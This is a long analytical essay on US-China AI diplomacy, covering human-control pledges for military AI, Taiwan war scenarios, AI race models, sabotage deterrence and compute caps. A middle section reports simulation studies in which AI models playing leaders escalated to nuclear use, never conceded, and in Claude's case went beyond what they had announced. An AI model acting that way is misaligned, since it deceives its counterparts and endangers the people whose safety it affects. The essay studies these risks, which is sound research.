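Joe Biden and Xi made the nuclear pledge in Lima on 16 November 2024, when, by both governments' accounts, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge required little change from either leader, since few leaders want a machine to make that decision for them. The main exception is a government that fears a surprise attack would kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation. It could transmit launch orders after an attack had destroyed Moscow, though a human crew seems to have made the final decision. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and so has more reason to fear such an attack, so the pledge probably restricts China slightly more.

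Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a list of the results as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two countries agreed to hold a regular "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

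The White House announced the same dialogue and channel but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this name. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The choice of name hardly matters in itself, but the White House reported an agreement that Beijing left out of its own account.

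Neither government has explained the channel's purpose in detail. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American officials had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report or what the other should do after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

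Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in a speech that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, according to AsiaOne, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

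The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not mention military action, so Xi's sentence could equally be about civilian models that escape their operators' control.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
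|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military action by AI without human involvement | AI always remains under human control |

Xi may have agreed despite the omission. Chinese summaries leave out a great deal, and a promise of human control fits what China has said about autonomous weapons since 2018. But a promise that appears in only one side's account does little to create the shared expectation that, in Morrow's theory, makes restraint stable. The Sussex pledge of 1916 had the same problem, because Germany considered its promise conditional and the United States did not.

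The leaders could clarify the promise in mid-December, when they plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne. Tariffs are likely to take up much of that meeting. The wider G20 is unlikely to help, since the United States has asked it not to govern AI, according to Stan. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has said that the dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

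### What counts as "major", and who is "involved"

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways in one interview. In the broadest version, humans are always involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In another, autonomy is ruled out only in major military actions. In the narrowest, nobody should launch a major operation without human involvement.

Whether the drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 would break a pledge of human control depends on the pledge's wording. A person apparently sent the drone there, and its software then chose what to hit. The strike would probably break the broadest version of the pledge, since no human took part in the final choice. It would not break the narrowest, because a single drone is not a major operation and a person had launched it.

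The term "SI" adds another loophole. The Trump administration uses it for AI in general, but a government could later argue that it means only the most capable models. That reading could exclude the software on a cheap drone, which recognises only a few kinds of object.

A government could define "major" by the number of people killed, the kind of target or the size of the force, but each definition is easy to get around. One missile could sink an aircraft carrier with 5,000 people on board, while 5,000 drones might each destroy a single truck. If the limit applies to each attack, all the drones stay under it. If the whole campaign counts as one action, a general can satisfy the rule by signing an order on the first day and leaving the rest to machines.

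"Involved" is at least as open to interpretation. Suppose 600 landing craft cross the Taiwan Strait in ten hours and one officer supervises the drones that attack them. The officer might have to approve every attack, with an average of one minute for each. The drones might instead attack unless the officer objects within ten seconds, or the officer might mark out an area in the morning and let the drones attack every vessel in it. In all three cases, a government could truthfully say that a human was involved.

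American policy already leaves room for this. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not human approval of every target. Warships in both navies carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. Hardly anyone objects to those guns, but a promise about "any" military decision would need an exception for them, and that exception might then be used to permit other weapons.

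Even a person who has to approve each attack may provide little control. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. The software had misclassified the aircraft as missiles, and the crews had very little time to question it. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers in the Gaza war often spent about 20 seconds checking a human target that an AI system had suggested. The Israeli army disputed the report and said its analysts had to verify targets independently.

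The Lima pledge is much clearer than the Shenzhen understanding because using a nuclear weapon is a single, rare decision that normally belongs to a head of government. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, made by far more people. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither has described any way to verify it. Little could be verified in peacetime anyway, since it covers only the use of military AI systems.

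### Chip restrictions in the same week

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He also said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

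He is right that two rivals can compete over a technology and still agree not to use it in certain ways. Chip restrictions would also do little to stop China from breaking the pledge with simple weapons like the Zaporizhzhia drones, which need only cheap computers. The restrictions could matter more for systems that plan a campaign or search satellite images for thousands of targets, because these need much more computing power.

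But the policy works against reciprocity. If it succeeds, China will be less able to answer an American breach with comparable systems, which raises P for the United States, its payoff when neither side keeps the rule. Chinese officials may also conclude that Washington wants to restrain both sides' military AI only while the United States is ahead. Bessent gave them some reason to think so in May 2026, when he said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This calculation would also depend on the actual size of the American lead and how long either side expects it to last.

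### Taiwan: the losing side goes silent

For a 2023 report, the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran 24 war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China failed to conquer the island in most of them, but the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and many other large ships defending it. Either government could therefore be losing such a war within weeks.

In this version, China is losing. American attacks have sunk much of its landing fleet, and tens of thousands of its soldiers are stranded on Taiwan's beaches. Jamming and strikes on headquarters have cut off the coastal units that could still protect them. Those units have missiles and drones that can find ships on their own, but they have no orders to fire.

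The decisive choice may come long before this moment, when a general decides what the weapons should do if contact is lost. Say that firing without orders gains 1 if the silence comes from an enemy attack, and costs C if it comes from a fault and the weapons hit something they should have left alone. If p is the chance that silence means an attack, the automatic setting pays when

p > C / (1 + C)

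In peacetime, a mistaken attack might start a war. If C is 50, p has to exceed 0.98. Ships sometimes cut the undersea cables around Taiwan, by accident or on purpose, so silence alone is far from enough evidence. In the second week of a war, a mistake might sink a neutral freighter when thousands of people are already dying. If C falls to 0.5, p only has to exceed 0.33. A careful commander could therefore leave the setting off for years and switch it on within days of the first shots.

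Beijing could then argue that it had kept its promise because a human chose the setting and the area. An exception for lost contact could erode the pledge, much as the exception for darkened ships helped erode the prize rules.

The history of gas warfare is more encouraging, because losing governments mostly did not use gas against enemies who could retaliate. After a failed invasion, China would still have its cities, trade and nuclear weapons to protect, so its position would be closer to Saddam Hussein's in 1991 than to Germany's in 1945.

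But China's leaders might expect to lose power if they lost Taiwan, and would then care less about later retaliation against their country. Autonomous weapons are also most useful when radio links fail, so they could still change the result, as gas might have done on British beaches in 1940.

The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter China either, because an American captain whose ship is hit by a missile cannot know whether a Chinese officer approved the shot. Both sides might stop requiring human approval early, each believing that the other already had.

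The United States and Taiwan face the same temptation. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the region, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay an invasion while help arrived. People can stay in control of the drones if the radio links hold. If the links fail, an American commander would have to choose between letting the drones select and attack targets on their own and letting the invasion fleet through. Taiwan would face that choice sooner, and it is not a party to the pledges, which are between Washington and Beijing.

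The incident channel might keep a genuine mistake from escalating, if both sides used it. But China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues for building a habit of talking before a crisis. That would help, but a government that was cheating would also blame a software fault. In 1939 a German staff officer proposed a similar deception, in which submarine captains would make false log entries.

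### Taiwan: the winning side wants speed

Now suppose the United States stays out of a war over Taiwan, and China defeats Taiwan's navy and air force within days. China wants to finish quickly, before the United States changes its mind, and Chinese officers think approving each strike wastes time.

The problem here is P, because even if Taiwan had autonomous drones of its own, breaking the rule in reply would add little to what China was already suffering. The threat of ending the rule would therefore hardly deter Beijing, just as Italy had little to fear from Ethiopia. Saddam's gas attacks on Iraqi rebels in March 1991 are a closer parallel, because Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and could claim that a promise made to the United States does not apply there.

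Morrow's data show that stronger states break rules sooner, as the American navy did with the submarine rules in 1941. His late cases do not show that sides close to victory are especially likely to break them.

But the winner may gain less from removing humans than its officers expect. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran in February 2026, by their own count. If ten teams had shared 1,000 approvals over 24 hours, each would have had more than 14 minutes per target. Software that finds targets and prepares the strike saves far more time than removing the final approval does. If automation raises T only to 3.2, with R at 3 and P at 2, the winner keeps the rule when its d is at least 0.17, compared with 0.67 when T is 5. Restraint is much easier when the gain from breaking the rule is small, provided the victim can still do some harm in reply.

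Speed matters more against targets that move. A winning American force, for example, would want to destroy Chinese missile launchers in the few minutes after they leave cover and before they fire. But some of those launchers carry the DF-26, which can take a conventional or nuclear warhead. If machines destroyed them quickly and without visible pauses, Chinese leaders might think the United States was trying to disarm them before a nuclear attack. The United States could therefore provoke a nuclear response even if it did not fear similar attacks by Chinese machines.

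A losing side that has lost contact with its weapons is tempted to drop human involvement. A winning side has the officers and radio links to keep a person in the process, so it is more likely to reduce that person's role to a quick click and still call it involvement.

### What the machine might advise

A human who approves an attack will increasingly rely on AI to describe the situation and suggest what to do. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested how AI models behave in a nuclear crisis. In his February 2026 paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

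Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included territorial disputes and threats to a regime's survival. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. The roughly thirty available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen, to simulate accidents.

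At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In about three quarters of the games, the models threatened to attack each other's homelands with larger nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war was rarer: Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated severe attacks by GPT-5.2 to that level.

The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from small gestures to surrender, but none ever did, even when losing. At most, a losing model reduced the violence for a while. This looks like "gambling for resurrection", in which a leader facing defeat takes risks to avoid losing office or life, though the models had neither to lose.

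Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. In games with no fixed end, it was cautious, tried to limit casualties and never won. When it knew which turn would be the last, it won 75% of the time, sometimes after waiting until the last few turns and then escalating sharply. The repeated game predicts something similar when there is no next round. Claude's behaviour is more directly relevant to promises. When little was at stake, it usually did what it had announced, which built trust, but as the crisis worsened it often went further than it had said it would.

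These results are a warning, but they are weak evidence about a real war. The 75% figure rests on few results, because GPT-5.2 played only twelve games against the other models. Payne had no human players to compare with the models. Holding more territory counted as winning, and the models did not suffer from any destruction they helped cause. A model may also treat such a scenario as a game, in which players often use every available option. Newer models have since replaced all three.

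The models were also playing leaders, whereas a real officer would ask them for advice, so a model's suggestion of a nuclear strike would be dangerous only if the officer followed it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily people follow an AI's advice by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with or without its help. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those with more experience were better at judging when to trust it. That makes training an important part of human control. But the participants were safe at a computer, and an officer under attack has less time to question a recommendation.

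Two 2024 studies of much older models had suggested something similar. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let five models run eight imaginary countries, and found that all five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in rare cases to nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models' responses matched the experts' on many choices but differed on individual actions, and telling the models to imitate people with very different views changed their answers surprisingly little. If a losing government consults a model for a cautious second opinion, telling the model to be cautious may therefore not be enough to get one.

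### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States is also divided over what limits its own armed forces should accept. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave the AI company Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

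Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough to control them. He offered to work with the department to make the technology more reliable.

The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a company deciding what the armed forces could do. Officials argued that a commander could not stop to ask a supplier for permission in an emergency, such as a nuclear missile heading for the United States. They said Amodei had suggested they could call him. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to let the department use Claude for missile defence.

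On 27 February, after Anthropic had let a deadline pass, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave some of them six months to switch. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had mainly used for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said kept humans responsible for the use of force while allowing all lawful uses. The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces reportedly kept using Claude in it.

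Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended Trump's order and Hegseth's label, writing that the government appeared to be punishing the company for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law while it considered the case. The two rulings left Anthropic excluded from Defense Department contracts but free to sell to other agencies. Relations with the rest of the government had improved by May, when Bessent, according to The Daily Signal, called Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "very good partners".

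The department reasonably argues that elected governments should set the rules of war, but the only rules it offered were existing law and its own policy. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite its policy at any time, including during a war. A contract with a supplier would have been somewhat harder to change, but it would not have constrained the department much, since the department announced an agreement with a competitor in less than a day.

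Chinese officials could follow the dispute in the news. The Pentagon said it did not want weapons without human involvement, then punished a company that asked for that commitment in writing. Nine months later, Bessent announced that Trump had promised Xi much the same thing. Beijing may well believe that Trump meant it, but has less reason to believe that the promise would bind an American commander who was losing ships in the Taiwan Strait.

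## Limits on advanced AI when one country is ahead

The Shenzhen pledge concerns what armed forces let AI do, while other proposals would limit which AI systems anyone may build or deploy. Supporters of these other proposals worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. The first country to build it might gain lasting power over all the others, or might lose control of the AI, with disastrous results for everyone. A country that expects to win this race has little desire to stop, and its rivals would have no comparable system to respond with if it broke a promise.

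### How far behind China is

The American government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated in May 2026 that China was about eight months behind the United States. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind.

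The choice of tests explains the difference. V4 correctly answered 90% of a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 96% of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, but not to ones they have never seen. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results. However, it belongs to the Commerce Department, which restricts China's access to chips and has an interest in showing that the restrictions work.

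News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. Stanford University's annual AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence calculated 6% for June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. China Daily, a state newspaper, gave about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures compare scores and give little indication of how far behind China is in time. On the science questions, V4 was only six points behind GPT-5.5 but made two and a half times as many mistakes.

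Estimates of the lead in months also vary with how analysts combine tests. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, compared two indexes after the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. The index from the firm Artificial Analysis gives more than half its weight to short programming tasks and to tasks in which a model works as an agent. The research group Epoch AI estimates each test's difficulty from the results and gives models more credit for passing hard ones.

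| Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests its developer reported | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Kimi K3, on the Epoch index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Average since 2023, on the Epoch index | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Forecast time for Chinese models to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 | About 11 months |

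All rows but the last measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. The last row is a forecast of how long Chinese developers will need to match a particular American model, which takes longer if American progress is faster.

The gap also depends on the task. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested models on 41 software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. By October, however, DeepSeek had come second in a cybersecurity ranking, and Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index (박, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, 2026). Unreleased models make the size of the gap more uncertain. For example, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from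 late February, six weeks before the company announced it.

The gap in compute, the specialised chips that train and run these models, is probably much wider. Epoch's 2025 count of known AI clusters found about three quarters of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China, though the count covered at most a fifth of the world total. Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting chips abroad and training on the outputs of American models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes how the American government and American AI companies moved against both practices in November 2026. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

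The United States therefore seems to be between a few weeks and most of a year ahead in models, and several times ahead in chips. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap between models "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the size of a lead affects the care that rivals take. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

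A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore stays out of the race as long as

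s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. With hostility at 0.8 and a small lead of 0.1, safety is 0.125 and the chance of disaster is 87.5%. With a lead of 0.6, safety rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25%. Halving hostility to 0.4 doubles safety to 0.25 with the small lead and eliminates the chance of disaster with the large lead.

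Knowing more about a rival can make the race more dangerous. If two teams have e = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the formulas give a risk of disaster of zero when neither team knows either capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both know both. A team that knows nothing gains little from cutting safety, because the cut will probably not change who wins. A leader has good reason to cut safety if it discovers a rival close behind and less reason if it discovers a large lead, but on average the knowledge increases the risk. This is a problem for arms control, because inspectors who check a limit may also reveal how close the race is.

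### When the laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds luck and learning to the race. Two states each have one of three levels of technical knowledge, and in every round each has some chance of moving up a level. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no risk of causing a disaster.

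The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is the level of hostility, and both get −1 after a disaster. Because e is always below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Suppose e is 0.8 and the leader will win unless the laggard deploys its best system, which has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Losing to the leader is a loss of 0.8 to the laggard and a disaster is a loss of 1, so the risk of disaster adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the laggard is slightly behind and deploying gives it a 20% chance of winning, its expected gain is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so it deploys. If it is so far behind that its chance is only 2%, the expected gain is 0.016, which is less than 0.02, so it waits.

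The main result is that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. When the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard takes big risks while it is behind. It becomes more careful if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from an AI system it understands better. The leader may also take more risk, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. When hostility is moderate or the laggard is very weak, the laggard waits, and the danger grows as it catches up.

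Both papers find that a very large lead lowers the risk of an accident, but they disagree about what happens when a small lead disappears. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the best score always wins and that nobody learns anything during the race, so evenly matched rivals cut safety to almost nothing to get ahead. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that is behind can still win, and a state that waits may learn to build the same technology more safely. Which model fits AI better depends largely on whether developers would learn much about safety from a few months' delay.

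*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds that people who were behind in a game chose unsafe development more often, somewhat like the desperate laggards. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. An experimental game cannot show how a government would act, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the laggard's gamble as a product of the mathematics alone.

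Neither model includes a treaty, and both assume that the contest ends when one side succeeds. If several countries could profit from powerful AI, as they do from electricity, a country would lose much less by coming second, and e would be low.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that is behind in AI could still damage the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under this theory, a state would not try to gain dominance through AI because it would expect its rivals to spy on the project, corrupt its software, cut its power or, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

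In the repeated game, this threat lowers P, the leader's payoff once nobody keeps the rule, even if the laggard has no comparable model. It could therefore fix the main weakness of reciprocity between a leader and a laggard.

Analysts at RAND and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published objections within weeks. One difficulty is knowing when to attack. A missile launch is obvious, but a dangerous advance in AI may look from outside like routine work in a large data centre. If the lagging country waits for proof, it may be too late, but if it attacks too early, it may start a war over an ordinary product.

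Sabotage also tends to delay a project rather than stop it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, yet Iran went on enriching uranium. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places and resume training after an attack. If a country is eight months behind and its attack delays the leader by three months, it is still five months behind and has angered a better-armed enemy.

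The leader can use the same methods, probably more effectively. American agencies could try to sabotage Chinese projects while American companies kept working, which would widen the lead that the threat of sabotage was supposed to discourage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) identifies another limit of the comparison with nuclear deterrence. AI is a general-purpose technology, so a data centre that a rival wants to destroy may also serve hospitals and banks.

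Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence does not need an exact red line, since nuclear powers relied on vague ones for decades. They added that ordinary espionage can reveal a great deal about a company's plans. *Superintelligence Strategy* says it does not recommend attacks. It describes a dynamic that may soon exist because states already have the means and motive to attack, and it proposes ways to make that dynamic more stable.

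That reply is strongest as a prediction. A nuclear power that believed it was about to lose everything would probably consider sabotage, whatever theorists recommended. The threat of sabotage is much weaker as a way to enforce a limit, because each side would have to guess what the other is building and what it would tolerate. The threat may be most useful as a reason to negotiate, since two governments that fear surprise attacks on their data centres would both gain from agreeing on what would provoke one.

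### A cap on computing power

Under a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4 in 2022. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because better methods would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the cap. If the compute needed for a given result fell by two thirds each year, a cap with a tenfold safety margin would lose that margin in about two years.

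This cap would be the same for every country, unlike the Washington naval ratios, which locked Japan into an inferior position. A laggard could eventually reach the limit and be level with the leader on any new models. That makes the cap attractive to a laggard but unattractive to a leader, which would give up a race it expected to win. The laggard would also have less reason to cheat than it has to race now, if it believed the leader was complying.

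The laggard might have trouble believing this, because equal limits on training leave unequal stocks of chips. Suppose a model that would give a decisive advantage needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice. A leader that secretly used 100,000 chips would finish in about five months, while a laggard with 20,000 would need two years. Because the leader could break the agreement and finish so much sooner, the laggard might ask for a limit on the chips themselves, or for the leader to move some of them to a place where neither side could use them alone. The leader would then be giving up hardware as well as a future model.

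A trailing country that accepted limits would therefore need to detect violations quickly and be able to respond. It might resort to sabotage, which would be easier to justify if the leader was breaking a treaty and easier to target if inspectors had already located the leader's chips. A treaty and a threat of sabotage could thus support each other, but the leader would have to accept inspections whose findings could also be used to choose targets.

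No government has adopted the draft, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Paying the laggard

A leader could also give the laggard more reason for restraint by sharing the benefits of AI. It might offer access to its best models, chips for civilian use, medical discoveries or a share of the profits. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, sharing lowers e because losing to a generous rival is less bad. With a lead of 0.1, lowering e from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety from 0.125 to 0.5.

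The leader may break its promise to share the wealth from superintelligence once it has won, when the laggard is least able to enforce it. Access to a model on the leader's own computers is a weak guarantee, since the leader can quickly cut it off.

The leader's offer is more credible if the laggard receives the benefits early. Chips that have already been delivered, or a model that the laggard can run on its own machines, keep their value if the leader breaks its word. But they also help the laggard catch up, so the leader would be giving up part of its lead in exchange for restraint. It could provide the benefits in instalments, each small enough to risk and each conditional on compliance. The Iran deal similarly offered continuing trade, and Chinese leaders would remember that the United States cut it off.

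Stafford and colleagues find that sharing methods for making AI safer can backfire, even though it seems like the easiest concession to make, since both sides would suffer from a disaster. In one of their examples, with hostility at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful systems if the chance of disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Between 17% and 20%, a laggard holds back. Above 20%, the leader holds back too. An advance that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would make each attempt safer but would also tempt both states to make many more attempts. Once the technology is safe enough for both states to deploy anyway, further improvements do reduce the overall risk.

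The American restrictions of November 2026 make a bargain of this kind harder. A government that wanted to trade access for restraint would now have something valuable to offer, but Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt that the offer would last.

### What might make a leader stop

A leader may hold back because it fears its own system. With the earlier payoffs of 5 for breaking a rule alone and 3 for mutual restraint, suppose that a loss of control would cost the leader 10. If q is the chance of that, racing is worth

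5(1 − q) − 10q = 5 − 15q

which is less than 3 once q exceeds about 13%. Such a leader would keep the limit even if nobody could punish it for a breach. One that put the danger at 2% would race. A great deal therefore depends on an estimate about which experts disagree widely, and which officials may shade towards the policy they already prefer.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing raises the danger, because a careless developer can work faster than a careful one and because rivals find it harder to cooperate on safety. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aimed at human-level AI in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A country in the lead might conclude that it should slow down, or that it must finish before someone more reckless does.

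*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that fear of a shared disaster did not stop the nuclear arms race, and argues that competitors may accept some risk of human extinction to avoid their own defeat. Both race models exclude the most extreme version of this, in which a government prefers a disaster to a rival's victory (e above 1). In that case, a laggard facing certain defeat would gain even from a system that could only cause a disaster.

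The threat of sabotage gives a leader a second reason to accept limits, particularly if its data centres are few, large and hard to defend. A third reason is doubt about its lead. If American officials thought China was eight months behind, they might expect to win. If they thought the gap was only six weeks, or feared a secret Chinese project, a cap would look more attractive because it would protect them against losing, even though it would also stop them from winning.

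Uncertainty about a rival's progress can also push the leading country to continue. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany was ahead. In 1942, some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a fear that later calculations found to be groundless. American investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and Germany surrendered the following May. But the United States was still at war with Japan, so it continued the project and tested a bomb in July 1945.

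### The case for a clear lead

Some officials and strategists think a large lead is the best safeguard. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which opposes this view, traces it to the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who argued that a dominant power keeps the peace because it doesn't need to fight and weaker states can't hope to win. On this view, a country with a secure lead in AI can slow down for safety without being overtaken, while a treaty would restrain only the country that complied.

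The race models support this argument. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard with no hope of winning does not gamble. But a country trying to build such a lead may first have to pass through a range where its rival is desperate and still able to compete. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their results as advice to widen or narrow the gap, and suggest that reducing hostility may work better.

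*Mutually Assured Deregulation* identifies the other assumptions the argument needs, including that the lead will last and that safety rules would slow the leader enough to endanger it. The measured gaps make a lasting lead doubtful. On the Epoch index, Chinese models have been at most 14 months behind since 2023, despite years of export controls. The new chip restrictions may widen the gap, but Chinese developers have stayed close with far less compute.

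A large lead also does nothing to reassure the country that is behind. Even if China accepted that the United States would build superintelligence carefully, it might still fear how the United States would use it. That fear grows with the lead and gives China a reason to steal the model or sabotage the project.

The most practical objection is that the leading country's own companies are racing each other. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, safety depends on the distance between the two leading teams, and both are American. scaling01 finds that OpenAI and Anthropic have followed almost the same path on the Artificial Analysis index, so each may have only weeks to spare over the other, however far behind China is. Neither company can use the national lead for safety unless the other does too. The US government could require both to slow down, but that would place much the same limits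 on American companies as a treaty would place on China.

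## Monitoring that could hold between unequal rivals

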